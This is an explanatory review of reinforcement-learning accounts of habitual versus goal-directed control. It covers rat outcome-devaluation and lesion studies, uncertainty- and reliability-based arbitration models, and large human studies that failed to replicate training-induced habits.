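# Competing controllers trained by one reward signal in brains and artificial agents

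## Reward, value and controllers: the ideas the cases need

Many agents, living and artificial, use more than one process to choose their actions. A controller is a process that can favour one action over others by itself. Controllers in the same agent can favour different actions even when they all learned from the same rewards. In the standard example, from research on animal learning, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, while the lever is out of reach, an experimenter makes the rat ill whenever it eats the pellets, until it refuses them. When the lever comes back, a rat with moderate practice presses it less, but a rat with very long practice may keep pressing much as before, even though it would no longer eat the pellets.

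Everything this rat learned about the lever came from one kind of reward. Long practice still inclines it to press, but it also knows that the lever brings pellets, which it now dislikes, and this gives it a reason to leave the lever alone. This raises the question of whether an agent with a single reward can be in conflict with itself, which also applies to machines. A program that plays Go can combine an immediate judgement of the best move with a search through future positions, and a language model can answer at once or write out its reasoning first.

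*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes how psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century argued over two rival theories, each meant to explain all animal behaviour. Stimulus-response theorists held that learning strengthens a connection between what an animal senses and what it does. Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze forms a map of it and uses the map to find the food. Later researchers concluded that animals do both, and described them with terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by acting and observing the results.

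### Reward, value and policy

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a single number the agent receives as it acts, high for good outcomes and low or negative for bad ones. The goal of learning is to maximize the total reward over time. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The value of a situation is the total future reward the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy, usually with later rewards counting less. Actions have values in the same sense.

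An action can have high value without being rewarding in itself. The philosopher Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, an introduction to the field for philosophers of mind, gives the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans isn't rewarding, but it has high value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is. Grinding has that value only under a policy that goes on to brew the coffee, so it would have none for someone who always ground the beans and then left the house.

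In a machine, the designer writes the rule that produces the reward. Animals have no such designer. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal has to assign a worth to it. Haas reports that Juechems and Summerfield call this the paradox of reward. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that turn some sensations into reward, and people may also set themselves goals and draw reward from getting closer to them, but Haas leaves the matter open. The idea that an animal has one reward is therefore a hypothesis about its brain, and a simplified one, since partly separate brain systems deal with good and bad outcomes. The worth of an outcome can also change. Dolan and Dayan note that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. By the same logic, a food pellet is worth less to an animal that it has made ill.

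### Learning from prediction errors

An agent rarely knows the values it needs and has to estimate them from experience. One way is to predict the total reward, wait until all of it has arrived, and correct the prediction. Temporal-difference learning makes the correction sooner. Haas explains it with a weather forecast that comes originally from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday a 60% chance. There is no need to wait for Saturday to see that Monday's forecast was probably too high, and the method lowers it at once. The rule for values is:

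V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation and s′ the one that follows it. V(s) and V(s′) are the stored estimates of their values, and r is the reward that arrives on the way from one to the other. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The quantity in square brackets is the reward prediction error: what has arrived, plus the value now in prospect, minus what the agent expected. It is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. (Much evidence links brief bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons to this quantity.)

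Suppose that V(s) is 2, V(s′) is 5, the agent receives no reward between the two states, α is 0.2 and γ is 1. The prediction error is 0 + 5 − 2 = 3, and the new estimate of V(s) is 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6. The estimate rises even though the agent has received no reward, because s′ has better prospects than the agent expected.

The lever example also shows how slowly the rule forms these estimates. Suppose each trial has two steps. The rat first presses the lever, which drops a pellet into the tray, and then goes to the tray and eats. The pellet is worth 5, α is still 0.2 and γ is 1, and the estimated values of being at the lever and of having a pellet waiting both start at 0. On the first trial, pressing the lever doesn't change the lever's value, because the waiting pellet's value is still 0. Eating the pellet raises the waiting pellet's value to 1. On the second trial, the lever's value rises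 to 0.2 and the waiting pellet's to 1.8. The food's effect on the estimates moves back one step per trial, and the lever's value takes about thirty trials to reach 4.95.

### Choosing by stored value and choosing by prediction

A model-free controller chooses by stored values or action tendencies, without working out what an action will lead to. A model-based controller, or planner, uses an internal record of what leads to what (the "model") to predict the outcomes of the available actions, and evaluates those outcomes at the moment of choice. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) made the computational case for treating these as two controllers in one brain in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They call model-free learning "caching" because it stores a summary of past experience for later use, and planning "tree search" because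 the possible futures branch.

Their diagram of the lever task has four situations: the start, food delivered to the tray, food obtained, and no reward. Pressing the lever at the start leads to food delivered, and entering the tray from there leads to food obtained. Any other choice leads to no reward. The planner stores this whole structure, including the food at the end. The caching controller stores one number for each action in each situation, with no record of the outcome that the number stands for. If a pellet is worth 5, it stores 5 for pressing the lever at the start, 5 for entering the tray once the food is there, and 0 for every other action.

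Now suppose the pellet becomes worth 0 and the rat has an alternative worth 1, such as grooming in a corner. The planner follows the branch from lever to tray to pellet, finds 0 at the end, and favours grooming without any further experience with the lever. The model-free controller still favours the lever because its cached value for pressing is still 5. Before the change, both controllers favoured pressing, so an observer could not have told which one determined the rat's behaviour. Experimenters therefore use outcome devaluation to distinguish them. They make a reward undesirable after training and then test, with no further reward, whether the animal performs the action less often.

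The cached value of pressing falls only through presses that end in a worthless pellet. On the first such trial it stays at 5, because the waiting pellet still has its old stored value. It falls to 4.8 on the second trial and 4.48 on the third. With the same learning rate as before, it drops below grooming's value of 1 after fourteen trials.

An agent may keep values that can go badly out of date because planning takes a lot of computation. With three actions available at every step, a planner that looks ten steps ahead faces 59,049 possible sequences. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory, and *Motivational control of habits*, a brain-imaging study in people, likewise describes it as retrieving cached action values without constructing or searching a mental model. A planner that explores only some of the branches to save time can also get the answer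 wrong. However, planning makes better use of experience, because one new fact about the task immediately affects the predicted value of every action that leads to it, whereas caching updates the values of earlier actions step by step. According to Daw and colleagues, both controllers estimate the same values by different approximations, so each is more accurate in some circumstances. An agent that has both needs some form of arbitration, a process that determines which controller's choice the agent carries out or how much weight each controller gets.

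Both are forms of instrumental control, which chooses an action because of what it has brought about or will bring about. Haas also lists a Pavlovian system, which produces approach or withdrawal at the prospect of reward or harm, whether or not the response helps.

Psychologists' usual distinction between habitual and goal-directed action may not match the distinction between model-free and model-based control, although many writers treat the two as the same. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), a paper on simulating everyday human behaviour, cites recent accounts that tie habit to the strength an action gains from repetition. On such an account, a rat may press a lever simply because it has pressed it so often, without having stored a value for pressing. Reward would then affect the habit only indirectly, by having made the rat repeat the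 action, and it would be hard to argue that one reward signal trained both controllers.

### Disagreement, interference and persistent conflict

"Conflict" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, a commuter whose office has moved across town reaches a junction where the old route goes left and the new one goes right.

Two controllers disagree when they favour different actions in the same situation. The commuter's practice favours the left turn, while her knowledge of the move favours the right. She may turn right without delay, in which case her driving shows no sign of the disagreement.

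Interference means that one controller slows, biases or overrides another's output. The commuter's old route interferes with her new plan if she brakes late and hesitates, or finds herself halfway to the old office. Psychologists call heading to the old office a slip of action, in which a familiar cue triggers a well-practised action that no longer serves the person's goal.

Persistent conflict is disagreement that continues despite correct information and further training on the same reward. Normally, the commuter's habit of making the old left turn fades. The disagreement would be persistent if the commuter still had to resist turning left after driving to the new office every working day for three years and never gaining anything from the old turn.

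Both conditions are necessary. A planner with a false belief about the pellets may disagree with a cached value until someone corrects the belief. A cached value may also stay wrong simply because the planner keeps the rat away from the lever, so the rat never makes the presses that would lower the stored value of 5. Such a disagreement could last for years and still vanish within fourteen trials in which the rat presses the lever.

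Disagreement without interference is the hardest of the three to observe, since the action alone does not show it. Brain imaging can provide indirect evidence. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which Wunderlich and colleagues had people practise extensively at choosing within certain pairs of options, and separately had them plan through a branching three-step problem whose payoffs changed from trial to trial. In the scanner, some choices were between a practised pair and part of the branching problem. Activity in the caudate, a region deep in the brain, followed the planned value, and activity in the neighbouring putamen followed the cached one, even when the person did not choose that option. This suggests that both valuations were present at the moment of choice, but it does not show that the losing one affected what the person did.

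Each case below, from rats to language models, has to meet one of these three standards, and a case that meets the first may well fail the other two.

### Why the shared reward matters

If two processes pursued different rewards, that difference would be enough to explain conflict between them. Suppose that one part of a delivery robot earns points for speed and another for saving its battery. The two will favour different actions on every hill, and more training will only make each better at its own task. Controllers that share a reward cannot conflict for this reason. Two controllers that estimate the same total reward over the same agent's life might be expected to agree eventually. Where they do not, the cause must be a difference in what each has experienced, in the approximations each makes, or in how quickly each adjusts to a change.

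But reward need not affect both controllers in the same way. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which Gläscher and colleagues first taught people which choices led to which situations, without rewards, and only then told them what the final situations were worth. People immediately chose sensibly. They could not have relied on stored values, because they had not yet received any rewards. A planner can learn the layout of a task from errors in predicting which situation comes next, and it needs reward only to judge the final situations. *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning* (2026) models a planner with limited memory working beside a model-free learner. Here too, when the planner builds its model from general features of the environment, it can exploit a new reward quickly, whereas the model-free learner needs repeated rewarded experience.

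"Trained by the same reward" therefore describes a planner less precisely than it describes a cached value. In the lever example, the planner's value drops from 5 to 0 after a few meals that made the rat ill, with no lever present, while the cached value makes the same drop only through further lever presses.

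## Rats that press a lever for food they no longer want

Once a rat has learned to press the lever, the experimenter takes the lever away and makes the food unattractive in one of two ways. Adams and Dickinson, who first reported the effect of illness in 1981, let rats eat sucrose pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had the pellets and the illness at separate times. Other experimenters let the rat eat its fill of the food just before the test. Satiety wears off, so they can test the same rat twice, once full of the food it worked for and once full of another food.

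During the test, pressing the lever no longer brings food. If the pellets kept coming, the cached value of pressing would fall, and the experimenter could not tell a rat that relied on that value from one that had worked out the consequences beforehand. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. Any rat presses less once pressing stops bringing food, so experimenters compare how much rats press with and without devaluation of the food, testing both groups without food.

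Dolan and Dayan describe a companion test in which the experimenter leaves the food unchanged but makes it equally available whether or not the rat presses the lever. A rat that presses because pressing produces food should then press less.

In 1982 Adams varied how much rats practiced pressing the lever before the illness treatment. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less in the test than rats whose pellets had not been paired with illness. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their comparison group. A later modelling paper, *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, cites a long series of replications. For decades researchers treated it as a basic fact that, with practice, pressing stops being sensitive to the food's value.

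Dickinson argued in 1985 that practice makes rats insensitive to the food's value only indirectly, by making their pressing speed more uniform. Early in training, a rat presses at varying speeds and gets more food when it presses faster. After long practice its speed hardly varies, so it no longer experiences this connection. If this is right, a short period of training should also produce insensitivity when the reward schedule makes the connection weak, and Dickinson reported that it does. The connection is weak under an interval schedule, which rewards the first press after some time has passed, because extra presses bring very little extra food. A ratio schedule rewards the rat after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing always brings more food.

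### What brain damage does to the result

The main evidence for two controllers comes from rats with damage to particular brain regions. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, has an outer upper part (dorsolateral) and an inner upper part (dorsomedial). Daw and colleagues report that rats with damage to the dorsolateral part, or a loss of its dopamine supply, learn to press the lever more or less normally but remain sensitive to devaluation even after training that would make an intact rat insensitive. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the prelimbic cortex (a region at the front of the brain) or the basolateral amygdala become insensitive even after moderate training.

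Rats with damage to one brain region still adjust to the food's new value, and rats with damage to another do not, but both still press the lever. A single controller that grew more rigid with practice would not easily explain this difference. Each of the two controllers can apparently produce the behaviour alone, though they may not be equally independent at every stage. Dolan and Dayan note that prelimbic damage disrupts goal-directed behaviour if it occurs before training but not if it occurs afterwards, which suggests that the region matters more for acquiring this kind of control than for using it.

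A neighbouring region, the infralimbic cortex, provides a more direct sign of conflict. When experimenters temporarily inactivate it in overtrained rats that would otherwise ignore devaluation, the rats become sensitive to devaluation again. The inactivation cannot have taught them anything about pellets, so the information that the lever leads to an unwanted food must have survived the long training, and something in the intact brain must have kept it from governing their behaviour. This is interference rather than just disagreement, but it isn't evidence of persistent conflict, because the test gives the rat no opportunity to learn from devalued pellets. Dolan and Dayan also point out that no direct projection is known from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum, so it is unclear how the two cooperate in producing a habit.

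### Choosing the less uncertain controller

If either controller can produce lever pressing, something must determine which one does so in an intact rat. Daw and colleagues proposed that each controller estimates the value of every action and how uncertain that estimate is, and that the less uncertain estimate guides the choice.

In their model, the value of an action is the probability that it will eventually lead to reward, provided the animal acts as well as possible afterwards:

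Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all the situations that might follow, and "max" picks the best action in each. In a final situation, where there is nothing left to do, Q is the probability of reward. The value of pressing the lever therefore comes entirely from the probability of reward at the end of the chain, which devaluation sets to 0.

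The animal has to learn these probabilities, so each controller has a probability distribution over the possible values of Q. The mean of the distribution is the controller's value estimate, and the variance is its uncertainty. This uncertainty is different from risk. A lever that delivers food on half of all presses is risky, but after enough presses the animal can be quite sure that the probability is one half.

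The planner, a tree-search controller, learns a distribution over the possible structures of the task and searches through them to compute the value of each action. The caching controller stores a distribution over each action's value directly, and adjusts it to agree with the stored distributions for the situations that follow. For each action, the model uses the planner's mean if the planner's variance is smaller, and the cached mean otherwise. The agent then chooses an action at random with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the mean used for that action and a larger β makes the agent choose the best action more consistently.

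The two controllers share some sources of uncertainty. Both start with no knowledge of the task, and both gradually discount old experience because the task may have changed, so their uncertainty levels off above zero however long training lasts. Each controller also has its own source of uncertainty. A planner makes errors by skipping branches, which Daw and colleagues model as noise that builds up with each step of the search. Recalling a cached value adds almost no such noise, but the value depends on other estimates that may be wrong and are slow to change.

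Which controller is more certain can therefore change with training. Both began with the same uncertainty, but in all of the simulations the planner was more certain early in training because it could immediately apply each new experience to every action. As rewarded trials accumulated, the slowness of caching mattered less, while the noise in the planner's search remained. For the lever press, which is two steps from the food, the cached value eventually became more certain than the planner's estimate.

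In the devalued-pellet example, the cache still assigns pressing a value of 5, the planner assigns it 0, and both assign grooming 1. These values measure worth rather than probability, but the same rule applies. Suppose that after moderate training the cache has a variance of 4 and the planner a variance of 1. The planner is less uncertain, so pressing counts as 0 and the rat will probably groom. With β set to 1, it presses on about 27% of choices. After long training, the cache's variance has fallen to 0.4 while the planner's is still 1, so pressing counts as 5 and the rat presses on about 98% of choices.

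Neither value estimate changed between the two cases. The rule also ignores how far apart the estimates are, so it would have picked the same controller if the planner had valued the pellet at 4.9. A small variance does not mean that the cached value is still correct. It reflects a long, consistent history of good pellets, which the illness did not change because no lever was present. The rule picks the controller that has usually been more accurate, but the experimenter arranged an event that could not change this controller's estimate.

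Daw and colleagues mention a softer rule that averages the two estimates according to their certainty. If each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its variance, pressing is worth exactly 1 in the first case, the same as grooming, and about 3.6 in the second. The rat's behaviour would then be a compromise that neither controller would produce alone, and devaluation would partly reduce its pressing. A partial reduction is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from a blend in every rat or from a group in which some rats plan and others do not.

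### Actions near the food, and tasks with two foods

Entering the food tray is only one step from the food, so evaluating it takes the planner less search and adds less noise. In the simulations, the planner remained the more certain controller for this action however long training lasted. An overtrained rat should therefore keep pressing the lever for devalued food but become less inclined to look in the tray. Killcross and Coutureau found that tray entries were still sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, but Daw and colleagues call this evidence less persuasive than the rest. The effect was significant only when they pooled the control rats with two groups of brain-damaged rats, and few other experiments had reported on overtrained tray entries.

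The evidence is better for tasks with more than one action, such as those in which a rat can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another. The rat's experience is spread over more situations and actions, so it has less recent evidence about each, and the model favours the planner when evidence is scarce. The model therefore predicts that both actions will stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, and they do. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of habit research, cites many studies that found no habit after extensive training, including a classic study of this design.

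Because the model was built to explain these results, fitting them supports it less than a correct prediction would have. For some actions, devaluation reduces responding only if the animal has already tasted the food in its devalued state. The standard explanation is that the goal-directed system has to learn the food's new value from this taste. Daw and colleagues propose instead that tasting makes the planner more certain of a value it already has, so that the planner rather than the cache controls the action. If so, rats whose caching system is damaged should not need the taste, a prediction that goes against the standard explanation. The model also implies that unexpected changes in the task should favour planning, because they make relevant experience scarcer.

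### Rats that never stop caring about the outcome

More recent experiments suggest that the effect of long practice is much less dependable. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol on a ratio schedule. The experimenters tested them after 50 sessions and again after at least 100. Both times, the rats pressed less just after access to alcohol than just after access to sucrose, and the extra training did not significantly change this effect. The effect grew in some rats and shrank in others. Dickinson's account can accommodate the overall result, since on a ratio schedule faster pressing continues to bring more alcohol.

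It has more difficulty explaining the results of *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, in which rats worked for food on an interval schedule. Devaluation had no reliable effect on the groups tested after 2 and 8 sessions, but it did affect the group tested after 16. The rats therefore became sensitive to devaluation with practice, the reverse of the order Adams found. The model of Daw and colleagues has the same difficulty, because in its simulations the planner always starts as the more certain controller.

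Insensitivity can also appear quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session of this training but became insensitive within a few more sessions. They had practiced little, so the sudden appearance of the lever probably mattered. A conspicuous cue that always comes just before the same action may be enough to trigger that action.

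Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, acknowledge the conflicting animal findings and add that habits are even harder to produce in people. The older results need not be wrong. Schedules, cues and the number of available actions differ between experiments, and several of these differences affect the outcome in ways that either Dickinson or Daw and colleagues would expect. But the uncertainty model can explain rats that stay sensitive for 100 sessions by assuming that their searches have little noise, and rats that lose sensitivity within days by assuming that their searches are noisy. The length of training is therefore a poor test of the model unless someone measures that noise independently.

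Another problem with treating insensitivity as proof of a habit is that insensitivity is the absence of a difference between two conditions, and a small or variable group of animals can fail to show a difference for many reasons. The lesion studies provide stronger evidence, because damage to different regions changes the same measure in opposite directions. They support the existence of two controllers even if practice does not reliably transfer behaviour from one to the other.

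### Testing arbitration in the human brain

An experimenter can also test the arbitration rule without long training, by making one controller's predictions worse and observing whether the other gains influence. *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) reports a test of this kind on people in a brain scanner. The participants moved through a series of rooms on a screen, choosing left or right at two stages, and collected the coins in the last room they reached. The coins were red, yellow or blue, and before each round the participants learned which colour they could exchange for money.

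Changing which colour counted had much the same effect as devaluation, since a route that had led to valuable coins could suddenly lead to worthless ones. In some rounds every colour counted, so past success was a good enough guide. The experimenters also varied how reliably a choice led to a particular room, which made it harder for a planner to predict where it would end up.

Lee and colleagues used an arbitrator that tracks each controller's recent mistakes. Calculating the full variances of the earlier model would be a lot of work for a mechanism that is supposed to save effort. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, explain that the model-free controller's reliability falls as reward prediction errors accumulate. The planner's reliability falls with state prediction errors, which measure how surprising the next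 situation is. If the planner gave probability 0.9 to the room that appears, the error is 0.1, and if it gave that room only 0.1, the error is 0.9. A planner that has learned the odds has an average error of 0.18 when transitions go one way 90% of the time and 0.5 when they are a coin toss. The more reliable controller gets more weight but does not take over completely.

This model matched the participants' choices and brain activity better than the alternatives the team tested. Activity in two regions near the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked the reliability of each controller and the result of comparing them. The connection between these regions and the posterior putamen, which is active in model-free valuation, changed with the balance of control, but the team found no such change in the connections to planning regions. This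 suggests that arbitration works mainly by holding back the model-free controller when the planner is more reliable. In Fesenmaier (2014), *Researchers ID a brain mechanism that weighs decisions*, O'Doherty compares this to braking a car that is already in drive and suggests, as an idea still to be tested, that habit may be the default.

*Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* provides evidence that one of these regions exerts control, which brain imaging alone cannot establish. The experimenters passed weak electrical currents through the scalp over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the same area, using one current to excite it and another to inhibit it. The two currents shifted the balance between model-based and model-free learning in opposite directions.

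Reliability probably isn't the only factor that determines which controller guides behavior. Kim and colleagues scanned 22 people on a similar task in which the second stage offered either two or four options. Participants generally relied more on planning when there were four options, somewhat like the rats with two actions and two foods, although the researchers had expected the extra options to overwhelm planning. Participants fell back on model-free control only when the transitions were also unpredictable. A rule that compares past errors but ignores the difficulty of the present problem would not predict this interaction, so Kim and colleagues had to add the number of options to the model.

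It is also unclear how closely the model-free choices in these tasks resemble an overtrained rat's lever pressing. Nebe and colleagues point out that the rewards in such tasks keep changing, which tends to keep habits from forming. They also note that earlier studies found at most a very small association between model-free learning and insensitivity to devaluation in the same people. The imaging results therefore support arbitration between two ways of computing value more strongly than they support any particular explanation of why a rat keeps pressing.

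## Attempts to produce the same habits in people

Most attempts to reproduce the rat results in people have relied on satiety. Volunteers learn to press keys for two snacks, eat one of them until they want no more of it, then return to the keys for a test in which no snacks arrive. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) was the first paper to report that long practice made people insensitive to the change in a snack's value.

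Participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at fractal images, each paired with one key and one snack, either M&Ms or corn chips. They could press as often as they liked, and a new snack became available about every ten seconds. Interval schedules like this one tend to make rats insensitive to a reward's value soonest. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, while the three-day group kept pressing for it. Activity in the posterior putamen, which researchers regard as a human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum, increased over the three days.

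### Larger studies find no effect of training

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce habits through practice. Based on the effect size in the scanner study, 16 people should have been enough for an 80% chance of finding the effect again. Because small studies tend to exaggerate effects, de Wit and colleagues planned for at least 24 people in each group.

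| What people worked for | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an electric shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins, in the slips-of-action task | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | 2 sessions in one day | 12 sessions over three days |
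| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 session | 6 sessions over three days |

In the shock and noise experiments, participants pressed a left or right pedal to cancel the shock or noise on that side of the body. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode or removed one earphone, so one pedal no longer had a purpose. People in the shock experiment cut their responses on that side by 74% and on the other side by 2%, and the amount of training made no significant difference to this pattern. In the noise experiment, the effect of training came close to significance but didn't grow with practice. The group with 96 trials per signal was about as sensitive to the earphone's removal as the group with four. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, another avoidance study, also found no more habit after five times as much training, though all the training took place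 in one session.

The two snack experiments copied the original procedure as closely as possible. In New York, the three-day group made an average of 8,642 presses before the test, and the one-day group made 1,897. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten, and the three-day group was no less sensitive to having eaten it than the one-day group.

The one remaining difference was that de Wit and colleagues had not used a scanner. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) first ran the task on a larger scale outside the scanner, testing 306 people in five separate samples across four laboratories. In every sample, people pressed less for the devalued snack, and this reduction did not depend significantly on whether they had trained for one day or three.

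Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, then put 123 people in a scanner, about four times as many as in the original study. They had reasons to expect the scanner to matter, since the stress it can cause may promote habits and its noise may use up some of the attention that planning needs. But they found no effect of training on sensitivity to devaluation either (p = 0.567). Activity in the putamen as a whole fell over the three days. It appeared to rise near the spot that Tricomi and colleagues had identified, but not significantly.

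All three researchers who published the original study took part in the work by Pool and colleagues, and two of them took part in the scanner replication, so a misunderstood procedure is unlikely to explain the failed replications. The simplest explanation is that the original result, from 31 people, was a chance finding. But this does not settle the matter, because most people in the later studies did not behave like moderately trained rats.

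### Habits within a day, or snacks that people still wanted

Pool and colleagues scored each person by taking the change in pressing rate for the snack that was still valued and subtracting the change for the devalued one. Suppose someone pressed three times a second for each snack at the end of training, and in the test presses three times a second for the valued snack and once a second for the devalued one. The changes are 0 and −2, so the score is 2. Someone who keeps pressing three times a second for both snacks gets a score of 0, as one would expect from a habit.

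Pool and colleagues used a statistical method that looks for hidden groups in data. It divided the 306 people into 94 who adjusted to devaluation and 212 who adjusted little or not at all. The average drop in pressing came mainly from the smaller group. The larger group included about 68% of people after one day of training and 71% after three. A similar analysis by Gera and colleagues classed 33 of 60 people as habitual after one day and 36 of 57 after three.

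Both teams suggest that most participants had already formed a habit on the first day, which would have left little room for more training to make pressing more habitual. Pool and colleagues also had questionnaires from 199 people. They found that people with low levels of anxiety, worry and similar feelings became less sensitive with training, while those with high levels seemed insensitive from the start. Anxious people are less likely to volunteer for scanner studies, which might explain why the original experiment found an effect. The questionnaire analysis was exploratory, though, and Gera and colleagues found only a weak trend in the same direction.

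A rival explanation is that many participants still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat their winnings during the test, so they may have been collecting food for later. They may also have thought that the experimenter wanted a high score, or pressed because there was nothing else to do. In any of these cases, planning would also have led them to press, so the two controllers would not have been in conflict. De Wit and colleagues recorded how much people in New York ate before saying they wanted no more. The average was 40 grams, but the amounts ranged from 2.1 grams, about the weight of two M&Ms, to 144 grams.

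All the snack studies checked whether people liked or wanted the devalued snack less. On average they did, but an average drop can occur even if many individuals don't change. This seriously weakens any conclusion about which individuals had formed habits.

### Gold bars that cost money

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation* by keeping the task and replacing the snacks with money. Each fractal was paired with one key and a picture of either a diamond or a gold bar. Every diamond or gold bar that appeared during training added the same amount to the participant's final payment, up to €15. One group completed two blocks of training on one day, and the other completed 12 blocks over three days.

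After training, participants had to show they knew which fractal led to which picture. Of the 123 people who finished the experiment, 16 failed this check, leaving 107 for the analysis, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. Participants then read that there was a crisis and that getting one of the two pictures, such as gold, would now reduce their money. Anyone who understood this had no reason to save up gold for later. Participants rated how pleasant they found each picture, then went back to the keys for a test without pictures.

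People in both groups pressed much less for the picture that now cost them money, and the interaction between training and devaluation was not significant (p = 0.166). The same grouping method put 71 of the 107 participants in an outcome-sensitive cluster and 36 in an insensitive one, although Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted a single cluster. Even the people in the insensitive cluster adjusted their pressing to some degree, and their average score was about the same as that of people classed as sensitive in the earlier snack studies.

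People who trained longer were also more likely to be sensitive, the opposite of what a habit account predicts. The sensitive cluster included 31 of the 55 people who trained for one day and 40 of the 52 who trained for three. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the three-day group knew the task better and was less confused by the message.

Participants who found the devalued picture less pleasant, relative to the other one, adjusted their pressing more (rank correlation 0.32). In a reanalysis of the two earlier data sets, the correlations were 0.20 for Pool and colleagues and 0.28 for Gera and colleagues. How much people's hunger had fallen did not predict their pressing in either of those data sets. In the data of Pool and colleagues, the insensitive group seemed to like both snacks less than before to some extent, which would also make their pressing for the two similar.

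These correlations support the idea that some people who seemed to act out of habit were pursuing a snack they still liked, but the correlations are too small to show that this was true of all of them. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in people's ranks, and one of 0.20 for 4%. The real connection may well be stronger, because single ratings of pleasantness are crude measures.

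Part of the remainder comes from the score itself. A participant who presses only once every five seconds during training, and stops altogether when gold starts to cost money, scores at most 0.2, which is close enough to zero for the method to class them as insensitive. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found such participants, who never pressed for the devalued picture in the test but were still put in the insensitive cluster.

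The money experiment also had no comparison group with snacks and satiety, so the difference from earlier studies could come from the reward rather than from better devaluation. A written warning may also encourage people to plan in a way that a full stomach does not. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the experiments that find habits in people use explicit instructions too.

Still, a day of this training seems unlikely to produce a habit strong enough to control unhurried pressing, because most people given nearly the same training could stop when they had a clear reason to. They may nevertheless have had a habit. Someone could feel inclined to press for gold, remember the warning, and leave the key alone, in which case the test would record only the planner's choice.

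The disagreement also matters for other research. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, Nebe and colleagues used this task without the long-training condition because they assumed one day of training was enough to produce habits.

### Slips of action and useless responses

The slips-of-action task, which de Wit and colleagues used in their third experiment, is harder for the planner. Participants first learn by trial and error whether to press a left or right key for each of four pictures, and each correct response earns a particular coin. Before each block of the test, a screen shows all four coins for ten seconds, with a cross over the two that have lost their value. The pictures then appear one after another for a second each. Participants should respond to pictures that lead to good coins and hold back for the others, because responding to those now loses points. A response to a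 picture whose coin is crossed out is called a slip of action.

Clinical researchers have often used the task, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or addiction make more slips than others. But a slip can happen either because a strong habit triggers the key press before the person can stop it, or because the person doesn't know, or doesn't recall in time, which coin the picture leads to. Someone without that knowledge cannot work out when to hold back, even if the habit is weak.

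In the version that de Wit and colleagues used, each of the four blocks had two devalued coins, and every coin was devalued in two blocks. A participant with no habits might forget which coin one of the pictures leads to and respond to that picture every time to be safe. This participant would slip on two of the eight combinations of block and devalued picture, or 25% of the trials on which holding back was correct.

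De Wit and colleagues trained 43 people on two pictures for three days and on two others only on the last day. Slips were about equally common for both pairs. Knowledge of the coins was also close to perfect for both, so better knowledge of the practised pictures is unlikely to have hidden a growing habit. Since five times as much practice did not increase slips, de Wit and colleagues conclude that a high rate of slips in compulsive patients may reflect weak planning rather than strong habits.

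A contingency-degradation test avoids some of these difficulties because it leaves the reward's value unchanged. As in the companion test with rats, the experimenter weakens the connection between response and reward, measured as the probability of a reward after a response minus its probability without one. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that this method is no better than outcome devaluation at detecting habits formed over three days.

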